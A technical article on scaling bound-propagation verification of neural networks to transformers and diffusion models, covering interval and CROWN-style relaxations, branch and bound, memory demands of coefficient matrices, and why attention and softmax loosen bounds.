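# Scaling neural network verification to transformers and diffusion models: memory, parallelism and precision

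## How bound propagation verifies a network

Neural network verification means proving that a property of a network's output holds for every input in a given set. Testing cannot do this, because the set contains too many inputs to run one by one. Typical subjects are networks that steer aircraft, control machines or recognise images. Most current tools rely on bound propagation, which starts from the range of each input and computes limits on the values in each layer until it reaches the output. This works well on fully connected and convolutional networks of moderate size, but much less well on transformers, the architecture behind language models, and on diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. On these networks, the computation either runs out of memory or produces limits too wide to prove anything.

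### The verification problem

A verifier treats a network as a function f that maps a list of numbers, such as the pixels of an image, to another list of numbers. The network alternates between linear layers, which multiply their input by a weight matrix W and add a vector b, and simple nonlinear functions. The most common of these nonlinear functions is ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. A verification problem specifies a set of allowed inputs and a property. The task is to determine whether the output has the property for every input in the set. An equivalent task is to determine whether a counterexample exists, meaning an allowed input that breaks the property. The property holds if there is no counterexample.

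Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, describe local robustness as the most widely studied property. Take an image x₀ that a classifier assigns correctly to class c, and let every pixel move by at most ε, the perturbation radius. The classifier is robust at x₀ if it still answers c for every image in that box. Since a classifier computes one score per class and picks the highest, this amounts to a statement about margins:

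f_c(x) − f_j(x) > 0 for every other class j and every x in the box.

A network with ten classes has nine margins to check. Each margin is a linear combination of outputs, so a verifier can fold it into the last layer. The network then outputs a single number F(x), and the verifier checks whether F(x) > 0 everywhere in the box.

An exact answer requires finding the minimum of F over the box, which is NP-complete for ReLU networks. Verifiers therefore start by computing a lower bound on F, which takes less computation. If the bound is positive, the property holds. If it is negative, the result is inconclusive, because F may drop below zero somewhere in the box or the bound may just be loose.

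A verifier is sound if it never reports a property as proved when the property is false. It is complete if, given enough time, it always either proves the property or finds a counterexample. Soundness alone is not enough, since a program that always returns bounds of minus infinity and plus infinity is sound but useless. A bound is called vacuous when it is correct but too wide to prove the property of interest, and tightness is how close the computed bounds are to the true range. Most of the difficulty with large networks is in achieving tight bounds and in the computation this requires.

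### Intervals, and what they lose

The simplest method, interval propagation (IBP), carries a separate lower bound l and upper bound u for each neuron through the layers. Write W⁺ for the weight matrix with its negative entries set to zero, and W⁻ for the matrix with its positive entries set to zero. For a linear layer y = Wx + b the new bounds are

l_y = W⁺l_x + W⁻u_x + b
u_y = W⁺u_x + W⁻l_x + b.

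Each output of a linear layer is smallest when the inputs with positive weights take their smallest values and the inputs with negative weights take their largest. For ReLU, applying the function to both ends of the input interval gives the output interval. Computing all the bounds takes a few times as much compute as an ordinary run of the network.

Its weakness already shows with two neurons, in an example from Vorobyov and Ilyushin. Let x₁ and x₂ each lie in [−1, 1], and let

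y₁ = x₁ + x₂, y₂ = x₁ − x₂, z = y₁ + y₂.

Interval propagation finds the exact range of y₁ and y₂, which is [−2, 2] for each. It then adds the two intervals and concludes that z lies in [−4, 4]. But z = 2x₁, so its true range is [−2, 2]. The computed range is too wide because interval propagation doesn't track that the two neurons share an input. To reach z = 4, both y₁ and y₂ would have to equal 2, which would require x₂ to be 1 and −1 at the same time.

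This loss of correlations is called the wrapping effect, and it compounds from layer to layer. Suppose a network applies the same two-neuron layer ten times with nothing in between. The true range of each output is [−32, 32], but interval propagation returns [−1024, 1024], because the interval widths double at every layer while the true range doubles only at every second layer. Vorobyov and Ilyushin note that the widths generally grow like ρᵏ over k layers, where ρ is the spectral radius (the largest absolute eigenvalue) of the weight matrix with each entry replaced by its absolute value.

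### Linear functions of the input

Linear bound propagation, whose standard form is called CROWN, avoids much of this by carrying linear functions instead of numbers. In the example, it works backward from z. Substituting for y₁ and y₂ gives z = (x₁ + x₂) + (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₁. The x₂ terms cancel before the method plugs in the input range, so the bounds on z are [−2, 2].

With purely linear layers this is ordinary algebra. ReLU is not linear, so the method puts a relaxation in its place, meaning simpler functions that enclose it from above and below. Suppose the input v of a ReLU lies between l and u. If l ≥ 0, ReLU passes v through unchanged. If u ≤ 0, the output is zero. Neither case needs any approximation. If l < 0 < u the neuron is unstable, and two straight lines enclose the function:

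αv ≤ ReLU(v) ≤ u(v − l)/(u − l), for any slope α between 0 and 1.

For l = −2 and u = 2, the upper line is v/2 + 1, which is 1 unit above the true value at v = 0. This gap grows as the interval widens.

Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, a tutorial partly by developers of that verifier, set out the backward pass step by step. Suppose the last stage of the network is F = c·ReLU(y), where c is a row of weights, y = Wz, and z is the output of the layer before. For a lower bound on F, the pass replaces each ReLU with its lower line where the entry of c is positive, and with its upper line where the entry is negative, since a negative weight turns an overestimate into an underestimate. That yields new coefficients on y, plus a constant. Substituting Wz for y multiplies the coefficients by W and leaves a linear function of z. The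 same two moves then repeat, layer by layer, until only the input remains:

F(x) ≥ a·x + b for every x in the box.

The minimum of a linear function a·x + b over a box of radius ε around x₀ is a·x₀ + b − ε(|a₁| + … + |aₙ|). If this is positive, the property is proved. When the verifier bounds many quantities at once, the coefficients form a matrix with one row per quantity, called the coefficient matrix or A-matrix. Its size becomes a problem in large networks.

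The relaxation of each ReLU needs the bounds l and u, which are called intermediate bounds. Interval propagation can compute them with little computation, but they are loose. A loose bound in an early layer gives a poor relaxation, which loosens every bound after it. Li and colleagues recommend a recursive method as the tightest, which treats each neuron in an earlier layer as if it were the output and runs a backward pass from there. Kern, Antal and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting-based Optimizable Linear Relaxations for General Activation Functions*, give the running time of this method as O(L²) for L layers, since every layer starts its own pass back to the input.

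### Better slopes

The lower line of an unstable ReLU is valid for every slope α between 0 and 1, and the choice can decide whether a proof succeeds. Keep y₁ and y₂ from the example and consider

F = ReLU(y₁) + ReLU(y₂) − x₁.

The true minimum of F is 0, but interval propagation gives a lower bound of −1. With the same slope α for both neurons, the backward pass gives F ≥ (2α − 1)x₁, whose minimum over the box is −|2α − 1|. A slope of 0 or 1 also gives −1, while a slope of ½ gives the true minimum of 0. The backward pass would prove F > −½ with any slope strictly between ¼ and ¾, but no others.

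α-CROWN searches for good slopes by gradient ascent on the bound. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Fast and Complete*, introduced it as a replacement for linear programming solvers, general-purpose optimisers to which earlier verifiers had handed the relaxed network. These solvers are slow and hard to run in parallel on GPUs. Every slope in the permitted range gives a sound bound, so the search can stop at any iteration without endangering the proof. Xu and colleagues report that it runs one or two orders of magnitude faster than the solver.

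Bound propagation with slopes optimised by gradient ascent is faster than a linear programming solver and can also give a tighter bound. With fixed intermediate bounds, it can at best equal the solver. But the intermediate bounds depend on the slopes of earlier layers, so gradient ascent can tighten them too. A linear program has to hold them fixed, because making them variables would make the problem nonlinear. Xu and colleagues show a case where this difference makes the optimised bound tighter than the solver's.

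Transformers mostly use smoother functions than ReLU, such as GELU, which have no such obvious pair of bounding lines. For these functions, Kern and colleagues choose a slope first, then shift the line up or down until it lies entirely above or below the function over the whole interval. Any slope then gives a sound line, so the same gradient search applies. They report verifying 7.8 times as many properties as existing methods in their best case.

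### Splitting the problem

Some true properties cannot be proved with any choice of slopes. Branch and bound then splits the problem into subproblems and bounds each one. For a ReLU network, the natural split takes one unstable neuron and treats the cases v ≥ 0 and v < 0 separately. The neuron is linear in each case, so its relaxation error disappears. If a subproblem's bound is positive, that subproblem is finished; otherwise the verifier splits another neuron. The property is proved once every subproblem has a positive bound. With n unstable neurons there can be 2ⁿ subproblems, so the method is practical only if most subproblems get a positive bound after few splits.

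The subproblems are independent, so Xu and colleagues could use a GPU to bound hundreds of them at a time. They tested three networks, the deepest of which was a small classifier for CIFAR-10 (32 × 32 colour images). On that network, a solver-based verifier took an average of 2,855 seconds per property and hit the one-hour limit on 54% of properties. Their method took an average of 82 seconds and hit the limit on 1.6%.

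A verifier can split the input box instead. Li and colleagues describe this for control problems, where the input is often a few physical quantities and a GPU can process tens of thousands of small boxes at once. Splitting the input is generally infeasible for images because the number of boxes grows exponentially with the number of pixels.

Splitting on neurons has a catch. The condition v ≥ 0 is itself a constraint on the input, and plain bound propagation makes the neuron linear but then drops the constraint. Take F again and split on y₁. In the case y₁ ≥ 0, ReLU(y₁) is just y₁, and the backward pass gives

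F ≥ αx₁ + (1 − α)x₂,

where α is now the slope for the second neuron. Over the full box the minimum is −1 whatever α is. So the split has made the bound worse than the 0 that good slopes gave without it. The reason is that the minimum lies at x₁ = x₂ = −1, where y₁ = −2, a point that does not belong to this subproblem at all.

β-CROWN, from Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*, puts the constraint back. It subtracts β·y₁ from the lower bound, with β ≥ 0. Inside the subproblem y₁ is never negative, so the subtraction can only lower the bound there, and the result stays sound for every β. Outside the subproblem y₁ is negative and the subtraction raises the function, which removes the spurious minimum. In the example, α = β = ½ makes both coefficients vanish and the bound returns to 0. The case y₁ < 0 works the same way with the sign reversed. The multipliers β join the slopes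 α in the same gradient search, one multiplier for each split neuron.

Completeness also depends on these constraints. Two splits can contradict each other, leaving a subproblem that contains no inputs. Xu and colleagues proved that branch and bound with plain bound propagation is incomplete because it can split every unstable neuron and still have a negative bound for an empty region. They called a linear programming solver in the rare cases where the search got stuck. Optimising β eliminates many of these empty regions without a solver, and Wang and colleagues report speedups of up to three orders of magnitude over branch and bound that relies on linear programming.

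### Transformers and diffusion samplers

The backward pass works on any computation that breaks down into elementary operations, provided each operation has a linear relaxation, so the network need not be a plain stack of layers. Transformers and diffusion models both qualify, though they pose different difficulties for the method.

A transformer works on tokens, which are pieces of text or patches of an image, each represented by a vector. Its central operation is attention. Three linear maps turn each token i into a query qᵢ, a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ. The attention score between tokens i and j is the scaled dot product

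sᵢⱼ = qᵢ·kⱼ / √d,

where d is the length of the query and key vectors. Softmax turns the scores of token i into positive weights that add up to one, by taking the exponential of each score and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The output for token i is the average of all the value vectors under these weights. A residual connection then adds the block's input back to this output, and layer normalisation rescales each token's vector by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. A small fully connected network applied to each token, with its own residual connection and normalisation, completes the block. A transformer stacks many such blocks, and each usually runs several attention operations, called heads, side by side.

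Each layer of a ReLU network multiplies its perturbed inputs by fixed weights. Attention multiplies perturbed queries by perturbed keys, and perturbed attention weights by perturbed values, so bound propagation must relax these multiplications as well as the nonlinear functions.

A diffusion sampler starts from an array of random noise the size of the desired image. A network estimates the noise in this array, given the current step number, and the sampler removes part of that estimate. The sampler repeats this denoising step, often dozens or hundreds of times, feeding each result back into the same network until the image is clean. To verify a property of the final image for a set of starting noises, a verifier has to carry bounds through every step, in effect through one very deep network that repeats the same layers.

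### The tools in 2026

Two connected tools, auto_LiRPA and α,β-CROWN, dominate this work. auto_LiRPA is a library that automatically derives bounds for any node in the computation of a PyTorch network. Its documentation lists interval propagation, CROWN, α-CROWN, β-CROWN, several hybrids and an extension of branch and bound to nonlinear functions other than ReLU. α,β-CROWN is the full verifier built on this library. It usually attacks the network first to find a counterexample, then tries bound propagation alone, and uses branch and bound only if both fail. If it runs out of time before reaching a result, it returns "unknown".

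Li and colleagues list matrix multiplication, softmax, GELU, means, square roots and division among the supported operators, which is enough to build the whole transformer block above. An operator counts as supported if it has a sound relaxation, though that relaxation may be loose or use a lot of memory.

In *Clip-and-Verify*, Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, who develop α,β-CROWN, report that it won the field's annual competition every year from 2021 to 2025. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that it came first again in July 2026, deciding 3,164 of the 3,373 instances in the main track. No other tool decided more, but the margin over the runner-up was small (2,344 points to 2,279), and the winning team had proposed seven of the track's 24 benchmarks, one of them jointly.

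Results from the same competition roughly show how much branch and bound helps. An entry called SuperSimple ran an attack, then CROWN and α-CROWN from auto_LiRPA, without branch and bound. It proved 544 properties in the main track, while α,β-CROWN proved 1,982. This comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of branch and bound, because SuperSimple ran on a machine without a GPU.

The competition's transformer benchmark consists of two image classifiers with 68,000 to 76,000 parameters, two or three layers and three attention heads. Its proposers deliberately made them shallow and narrow because transformers are hard to verify, and replaced layer normalisation with batch normalisation, which is a fixed linear map at run time. The perturbation radius is 1/255, a single brightness level in an ordinary image file. An image-generation benchmark includes larger networks with transformer parts,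 but only five input numbers vary. None of the benchmarks that Ladner and colleagues describe contains a diffusion model.

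## What fills the memory during verification

The competition's two-layer transformer has 0.3 MB of weights, but when Vorobyov and Ilyushin ran branch and bound on it, memory use peaked at 1,020 MB per GPU after only 78 subproblems. That is more than 3,000 times the size of the weights, so a network's size is a poor guide to how much memory verification needs. Most of the memory holds objects that an ordinary run of the network never creates.

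### What a verifier stores

An ordinary run of the network, or inference, needs the weights and the values of the layer it is computing, and it can discard those values once no later layer uses them. A verifier has to keep the intermediate bounds of every layer in memory until the last backward pass ends, because each pass goes through all the earlier layers and uses their bounds.

Five kinds of object take up memory. In the formulas, L is the number of layers, N the number of neurons in the whole network and Nₖ the number in layer k. R is the number of quantities that the verifier bounds at once, B the number of inputs or subproblems in a batch, and K the number of subproblems still undecided.

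| Object | Numbers stored | How long it stays in memory |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | L · h², for fully connected layers of width h | Throughout |
| Intermediate bounds | 2 · N · B | Until the batch is finished |
| Coefficient matrix | 2 · R · Nₖ · B, for lower and upper bounds | Until the pass reaches the next layer |
| Slope parameters | L · R · B · Nₖ, for layers of equal width | Throughout the gradient search |
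| Pending subproblems | K · (2N + slopes + splits) | Until each one is decided |

Each number takes 4 bytes in the usual 32-bit format.

For a single input, the intermediate bounds take little memory, since there are only two per neuron, but the total grows with the number of inputs the verifier handles at once. Vorobyov and Ilyushin tested a network with a 4,096-dimensional input and one hidden layer of 262,144 neurons, whose weights take about 4 GB. For a batch of 2,048 inputs, the hidden layer's lower and upper bounds take another 4 GB by calculation, and the measured peak was 26.8 GB.

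The number of slope parameters also grows with the number of quantities being bounded. The slopes that give the best bound on one margin are generally not the best for another, so α-CROWN stores a separate set for each margin, and each subproblem has its own sets. Vorobyov and Ilyushin found that the slopes took up about 1.5 GB for a small fully connected network with 1.5 MB of weights.

The gradient search also needs the coefficient matrices from every layer of the backward pass, whereas a single pass can overwrite each matrix with the next one. The search needs them all because it improves the slopes by differentiating the bound with respect to every slope. The verifier must either store the matrices or recompute them.

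Branch and bound then multiplies most of these objects by the number of subproblems. On the same small network, raising the batch from 512 to 4,096 subproblems increased the peak from 212 MB to 1,537 MB. Each additional subproblem took about 0.37 MB, so four subproblems take up as much memory as the weights. Subproblems waiting in the queue don't need coefficient matrices yet, but each needs a record of its splits, and usually its bounds and slopes as well, so that the verifier doesn't have to start again. This data can be kept in main memory, which is usually larger than the GPU's. The GPU machine that most teams chose for the competition has 128 GB of main memory and 24 GB on the GPU.

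### One row for each neuron

Bounding the nine margins of a ten-class classifier takes a coefficient matrix with only nine rows. The recursive method for intermediate bounds treats every neuron in a layer as an output, so its matrix has one row per neuron, which can mean hundreds of thousands.

Müller, Serre and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs*, contrast this with backpropagation, the algorithm used to train networks. Backpropagation also moves backward through the layers, but it starts from the training loss, a single number at the end of the network. A verifier also starts passes from middle layers, which typically have orders of magnitude more neurons than the last layer.

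If interval propagation already shows that a ReLU is stable, a tighter bound on its input would not improve the relaxation, so Müller and colleagues remove that neuron's row from the matrix. Rows for attention scores can't be removed this way, because the exponential in softmax is curved everywhere. Every score with a range of possible values needs a relaxation, however narrow the range.

In a fully connected network, a layer of width h has h² weights, and a matrix that bounds one such layer in terms of another has h² coefficients. Vorobyov and Ilyushin estimate the peak for L layers at (L + C)h² numbers, where C is the number of coefficient matrices in memory at once. Their measurements were well above this estimate. For four layers of width 8,192, the weights should take about 1 GB, but they measured 8.8 GB before computing any bounds and 14.8 GB at the peak. They attribute part of the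 excess to buffers that auto_LiRPA allocates while it builds its graph of the network.

Even this proportion does not hold for transformers, because they apply the same weights to every token. A linear layer of width w has w² weights, however many tokens there are. With n tokens, it has nw inputs and nw outputs, so a full coefficient matrix between them has n²w² entries, or n² times the number of weights.

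### A vision transformer in numbers

A standard vision transformer splits a 224 × 224 pixel image into 196 patches and adds one token that collects the result, giving 197 tokens. Each token is a vector of 768 numbers, and each block has 12 attention heads. The figures that follow are calculated from these dimensions, not measured.

Inference on this network takes little memory. The roughly 85 million weights in its twelve blocks take up 340 MB, and the largest set of values inside a block takes up 2.4 MB.

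For verification, the attention scores are a problem. Each head computes one score for every pair of tokens, so a block has 12 × 197² = 465,708 scores, and the verifier needs a lower and an upper bound on each before it can relax softmax. Suppose it bounds the scores of the second block with a backward pass to the input of the first block, which consists of 197 × 768 = 151,296 values. The coefficient matrix then has

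465,708 × 151,296 ≈ 7.0 × 10¹⁰ entries,

or 282 GB in 32-bit format. This covers only one side of the bound, and the other side needs a second matrix of the same size. By comparison, a single output margin needs one row of 151,296 coefficients, which takes up 0.6 MB.

A 24 GB GPU could hold about 40,000 of these rows if it held nothing else, so the verifier would have to split the scores into at least twelve chunks for each side and run a separate pass for each.

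The attention scores of the first block need much less memory. The score between tokens i and j is computed from the query of i and the key of j, so it depends on the vectors of only those two tokens. Each row therefore has at most 2 × 768 = 1,536 nonzero coefficients, about 1% of the total. A verifier that stores only these coefficients needs 2.9 GB.

The second block is different because its scores, when traced backward, come to depend on every token. At the input of the second block, a score depends on two tokens. The last operations of the first block are a small fully connected network and normalisation, which act on each token separately, so tracing the score back through them adds no more tokens. The first block's attention, however, computes each token's output from all 197 tokens, so from there back the score's row of coefficients is full.

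The fully connected network in each block expands every token to 3,072 values, which gives 605,184 neurons per block. Like the scores, these neurons have full rows, and because they come after attention, their rows are already full in the first block. The matrix that bounds them in terms of the block's input has 9.2 × 10¹⁰ entries and takes up 366 GB, more than the matrix for the scores.

The transformers in the competition do not reach this scale because their images are only 32 × 32 pixels, divided into four or sixteen patches. With three heads, sixteen patches give 3 × 16² = 768 scores per block, not counting any extra token.

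### Longer sequences and deeper networks

With n tokens of width w and H heads, there are Hn² scores and nw input values, so the matrix for the scores has Hwn³ entries. The matrix for the neurons of the fully connected part has 4w²n² entries. Doubling the number of tokens makes the first matrix eight times as large and the second four times as large. With the vision transformer's dimensions, the two are the same size at 256 tokens, and the matrix for the scores is larger for longer sequences. At 1,000 tokens, which is a short text for a current language model, the lower or upper bound on the scores would take up 37 TB by itself.

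Adding blocks does not enlarge this matrix, since each step of the backward pass replaces it with the one for the layer before. It does add passes, and those that start in later blocks cross more blocks. In a network of twelve blocks, the passes for the scores of blocks 2 to 12 make 1 + 2 + … + 11 = 66 block crossings in total, compared with one in a network of two blocks.

The memory for intermediate bounds grows in proportion to depth. About 2 million values per block need bounds, which take roughly 190 MB for twelve blocks and one subproblem. Slope optimisation needs far more memory. If the verifier optimises the slopes for the scores of the last block and keeps the full coefficient matrix at the input of each of the eleven blocks before it, those matrices alone take 3.1 TB. The number of slopes can grow with the square of the depth. In a fully connected network with L layers of width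 h, each neuron can have its own slopes for all the earlier layers, which makes L(L − 1)/2 · h² slopes per subproblem. For a diffusion sampler, the relevant depth is the total over all denoising steps.

*Robustness Verification for Transformers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) describes the same growth by dividing a transformer into m sub-layers, each a single operation such as a linear map, and counting the small coefficient matrices that link one token's position in one sub-layer to one position in another. A fully backward method has to compute O(m²n²) of these matrices because attention links every pair of positions. The matrices for the attention scores also get larger as n grows, since each token has n scores per head, which accounts for the third factor of n in the formula above.

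One method avoids backward passes through attention by carrying linear bounds forward through each attention layer, as functions of the perturbed tokens only. It runs backward passes just for the operations between attention layers. When a backward pass reaches an attention layer, it substitutes the forward bounds and goes straight to the input. This reduces the number of matrices to O(m²n) if few tokens are perturbed.

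To compare the combined method with a fully backward one, Shi and colleagues cut the hidden sizes of their networks by 75%, because the fully backward method was too computationally demanding at the original size. On Yelp reviews with one perturbed word, the fully backward method took 141 seconds and certified an average radius of 3.737, measured as the sum of the absolute changes to the word's vector. The combined method took 24 seconds and certified 3.729. Carrying all bounds forward took 12.6 seconds but certified only 2.173.

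This saving depends on how many input tokens can change. If only one token of the vision transformer changed, the forward bounds on the second block's scores would need 768 columns instead of 151,296, and their matrix would shrink from 282 GB to 1.4 GB. A backward pass would not benefit until it reached the input, because it has to carry coefficients for all the tokens up to that point. However, the usual robustness property for images lets every pixel change, and therefore every patch. The forward bounds then need a coefficient for every input value, and their matrix stays at 282 GB.

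### Why convolutional networks need less

A convolutional layer computes each neuron from a small window of the previous layer, often 3 × 3 positions. The window includes all the values, called channels, at each position. Each neuron therefore depends on a slightly larger part of the layer two steps back.

Müller and colleagues call this part the neuron's dependence set and give a formula for its size. Going back through a layer whose window has width f and moves s positions at a time, the width of the set changes from W to

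(W − 1) · s + f.

W starts at 1, the neuron itself. The number of coefficients in the neuron's row is at most W² times the number of channels.

A layer of 32 × 32 positions with 64 channels has 65,536 neurons, so a full coefficient matrix between two such layers would take up 17.2 GB. If windows are 3 positions wide and move one position at a time, the dependence set is 3 positions wide after one layer, 5 after two and 9 after four. The nonzero coefficients then take up at most 0.42 GB after two layers and 1.4 GB after four. The set needs sixteen layers to become as wide as the image, whereas a single attention layer makes a token depend on all the others. Windows that move two or more positions at a time widen the set faster, but they also leave fewer neurons in the later layers, and so fewer rows in the matrix.

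VGG-16, the largest network in the 2026 competition, shows how much memory this can save. It has 138 million parameters, more than the vision transformer above, and takes images of the same size, with 150,528 input values. Ladner and colleagues describe properties that range from changing a single pixel to changing all of these values. The first layer has 224 × 224 × 64 neurons, or about 3.2 million, nearly seven times the number of scores in one block of the transformer. A full matrix from these neurons to the input would take 1.9 TB. But each neuron depends on only 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 input values, so the nonzero coefficients fit in 0.35 GB.

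Verifying a network with local connections can still take a lot of memory, because branch and bound needs slope parameters. The larger of two CIFAR-100 image classifiers that Vorobyov and Ilyushin tested has about 95 MB of weights and more than 4 GB of slope parameters.

### Reported memory failures

How often tools run out of memory can't be determined from the competition's scores, because runtime errors, timeouts and answers of "unknown" all earn zero points. According to the tool descriptions that Ladner and colleagues reproduce, the developer of Agate, a new verifier, reduced the batch size on benchmarks with large networks. The team behind nnenum, which runs on ordinary processors, changed how the tool handles convolutional layers so that it uses less memory.

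Müller and colleagues tested 16 networks with between 3,010 and 967,000 neurons on a GPU with 16 GB of memory. The GPU version of CROWN available at the time used backward passes for all the intermediate bounds and ran out of memory on most of these networks, so they left it out of their comparison. They put the limit for standard matrix algorithms at about 170,000 neurons. General-purpose libraries such as PyTorch could not exploit the pattern of zeros in the coefficients of convolutional networks, so the CROWN code lost the savings that local connections offer. The team's own verifier, GPUPoly, stores only the dependence sets and handled all 16 networks, even though its protection against rounding error doubles the memory it needs.

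Another way to avoid these failures is to compute the intermediate bounds by interval propagation, which needs no coefficient matrix, and to run a backward pass only for the output margins. CROWN-IBP works this way, and Müller and colleagues compared it with GPUPoly. On the three ordinarily trained networks, GPUPoly proved 20,695 of 25,352 properties and CROWN-IBP proved none. On a network trained with CROWN-IBP, which makes a network easier to verify by this method, GPUPoly proved 9,338 properties and CROWN-IBP proved 9,332. Interval propagation can therefore replace the large coefficient matrices on networks trained for it, but on ordinary networks, saving that memory can mean that no properties are proved.

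## Why attention makes the bounds wide

A verifier with enough memory for every coefficient matrix can still fail on a transformer, because its bounds may be too wide to prove anything. In a ReLU network, only unstable neurons loosen the bounds. Attention and layer normalisation also loosen them in a transformer, and the error from one relaxation widens the ranges that the next must cover.

### The query-key product

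An attention score is a sum of products, one for each dimension of the head. Let x be one entry of a query and y the matching entry of a key, with l_x ≤ x ≤ u_x and l_y ≤ y ≤ u_y. Linear bounds on xy come from multiplying two factors that cannot be negative. Since x − l_x ≥ 0 and y − l_y ≥ 0,

(x − l_x)(y − l_y) ≥ 0, and therefore xy ≥ l_y·x + l_x·y − l_x·l_y.

The factors x − l_x and u_y − y give an upper bound in the same way:

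xy ≤ u_y·x + l_x·y − l_x·u_y.

Two more pairs of factors remain, and they give a second bound on each side:

xy ≥ u_y·x + u_x·y − u_x·u_y
xy ≤ l_y·x + u_x·y − u_x·l_y.

These four inequalities are the McCormick bounds. Each describes a plane that lies entirely below or above the curved surface z = xy. The backward pass can carry only one linear function per side, so the verifier has to choose one lower plane and one upper plane. Shi and colleagues chose the first of each listed above. They proved that no other plane on the same side leaves less volume between itself and the surface, although the second one listed for that side leaves the same volume.

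Subtracting the chosen lower plane from the chosen upper plane gives the gap between them:

(u_y − l_y)(x − l_x).

The gap is zero where x is smallest and grows to the product of the two widths where x is largest. With a head dimension of 64, a score adds up 64 products of query and key entries and divides the sum by √64 = 8. If every query entry has width w_x and every key entry has width w_y, the gap for one score therefore reaches 8·w_x·w_y. That is 0.08 when both widths are 0.1 and 8 when both are 1, so making both widths ten times as large makes the gap a hundred times as large.

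No choice of planes can remove this gap. Any upper plane must lie on or above the surface at the corners (l_x, l_y) and (u_x, u_y), and its height at the centre of the box is the average of its heights at those two corners, so at the centre it is at least w_x·w_y/4 above the true product. By the same argument at the other two corners, any lower plane is at least w_x·w_y/4 below the true product at the centre. The gap there is therefore at least w_x·w_y/2 for each product, or 4 per score when both widths are 1. The centre is usually the unperturbed input, where the verifier could compute the score exactly.

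The choice of planes does affect the bounds away from the centre. Suppose all the query and key entries lie between −½ and ½ and can vary independently. The true range of the score is then [−2, 2]. The planes of Shi and colleagues give [−6, 6], which is wider than the range from interval propagation, while planes halfway between the two McCormick bounds on each side give exactly [−2, 2]. On other boxes, one of the original planes gives tighter bounds. Liu, Zhang and Zhao point out in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) that neither plane is always best, and newer verifiers adjust the choice for each product.

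*Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (Ataei, 2026) traces the difficulty of verifying attention to this product. When two tokens vary in boxes and one of them supplies the query, it is NP-hard to decide whether the output of a single head can reach a given threshold. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can approximate the worst case to within 1/200 of the output's range on every such head, even when the score between the two tokens varies by no more than 2. If the query is fixed, each score depends on only one token, and the exact worst case takes polynomial time to compute. A fixed query is realistic only in the first block or at a position that attends to no perturbed token. In later blocks, the query usually varies even if its own input token does not.

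Ataei also measured the effect on GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 blocks of 12 heads. Each token that a head reads could move within a ball whose radius was a fixed percentage of the length of the token's vector. The table shows how far the bounds of CROWN and α-CROWN exceeded the worst case, as a multiple of the full range over which the head's output can move. Values are medians over all 144 heads and five prompts.

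| Radius | CROWN, query fixed | CROWN, query varying | α-CROWN, query fixed | α-CROWN, query varying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 0.020 | 0.186 | 0.016 | 0.159 |
| 0.5% | 0.053 | 0.636 | 0.042 | 0.527 |
| 1% | 0.113 | 2.17 | 0.090 | 1.72 |

At a radius of 1%, letting the query vary made CROWN's error about 19 times as large, bringing it to more than twice the output's range. Optimising the slopes reduced the error by about a fifth. On one prompt, Ataei increased α-CROWN's iterations from 20 to 500 and found almost no further improvement. Interval propagation was far worse, with errors of 9 to 19 times the output's range at these radii when the query varied.

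When the query varied, Ataei could compare only against the largest output found by a search, not the exact worst case. This hardly affects the comparison, because a slower method proved that, at the 1% radius, the true maximum typically exceeds that value by at most a tenth of the output's range. The test was also mild because each query attended to only five tokens.

### Softmax, one operation at a time

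Softmax turns the scores s₁, …, sₙ of one token into the weights

aⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / (exp(s₁) + … + exp(sₙ)).

Shi and colleagues relax softmax in four steps. They take the exponential of each score, add up the exponentials, take the reciprocal of the sum, and multiply each exponential by that reciprocal.

The exponential curves upward, so the chord, the straight line through its two endpoints, lies above it and any tangent lies below it. How well these lines fit depends on the range of the score. For scores between 0 and 0.08, the chord is never more than 0.1% above the curve, but for scores between 0 and 8, it reaches 2,206 at a point where the exponential is 372.

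The tangent must also stay positive over the whole range, because the sum of the exponentials ends up in a denominator, and if its lower bound reached zero, the reciprocal would have no finite upper bound. Shi and colleagues keep the tangent positive by having it touch the curve less than 1 above the lowest score. For a score between 0 and 8, their line touches at 0.99. The line is only 22 at a score of 8, where the exponential is 2,981, and 0.027 at a score of 0, where the exponential is 1. If every score has this range, the lower bound on the sum is 37 times too small, so the upper bound on the reciprocal is 37 times too large.

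The sum is linear and needs no relaxation, but its bounds include the errors of all n exponentials. The reciprocal also curves upward for positive inputs, so it is again bounded by a chord and a tangent. The last step multiplies the exponential by the reciprocal, and because both are uncertain, it uses the McCormick bounds again.

These two factors are also closely related, since every exponential is part of the sum that divides it. Interval propagation ignores this completely. Take two tokens whose scores each lie between −1 and 1:

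| Quantity | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Each exponential | 0.37 | 2.72 |
| Their sum | 0.74 | 5.44 |
| Reciprocal of the sum | 0.18 | 1.36 |
| Weight, by interval propagation | 0.07 | 3.69 |
| Weight, true range | 0.12 | 0.88 |

The computed upper limit is 3.69, although no attention weight can exceed 1. The calculation divides the largest possible numerator by a denominator in which the same exponential takes its smallest value. Linear bounds retain part of the relationship between numerator and denominator, because both remain functions of the same inputs, but each relaxation loses some of it.

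Dividing numerator and denominator by exp(s₁) avoids the final multiplication:

a₁ = 1 / (1 + exp(s₂ − s₁) + … + exp(sₙ − s₁)).

In the example, s₂ − s₁ lies between −2 and 2, and interval propagation on this form gives the true range. *Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function with Applications to Robustness Verification* (Wei, Wu and colleagues, 2023) starts from this form, derives curved bounds on the whole softmax, and proves that they are tighter than linear bounds on the separate steps.

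Even a perfect relaxation of softmax gives wide bounds on the attention weights when the score bounds are wide. Ataei shows that if each score lies in an interval of width at most Δ, each weight is within a factor of exp(Δ) of its value at the interval midpoints. This factor is 1.08 for Δ = 0.08, so the weights are almost fixed, but it is 2,981 for Δ = 8, which allows nearly any weights.

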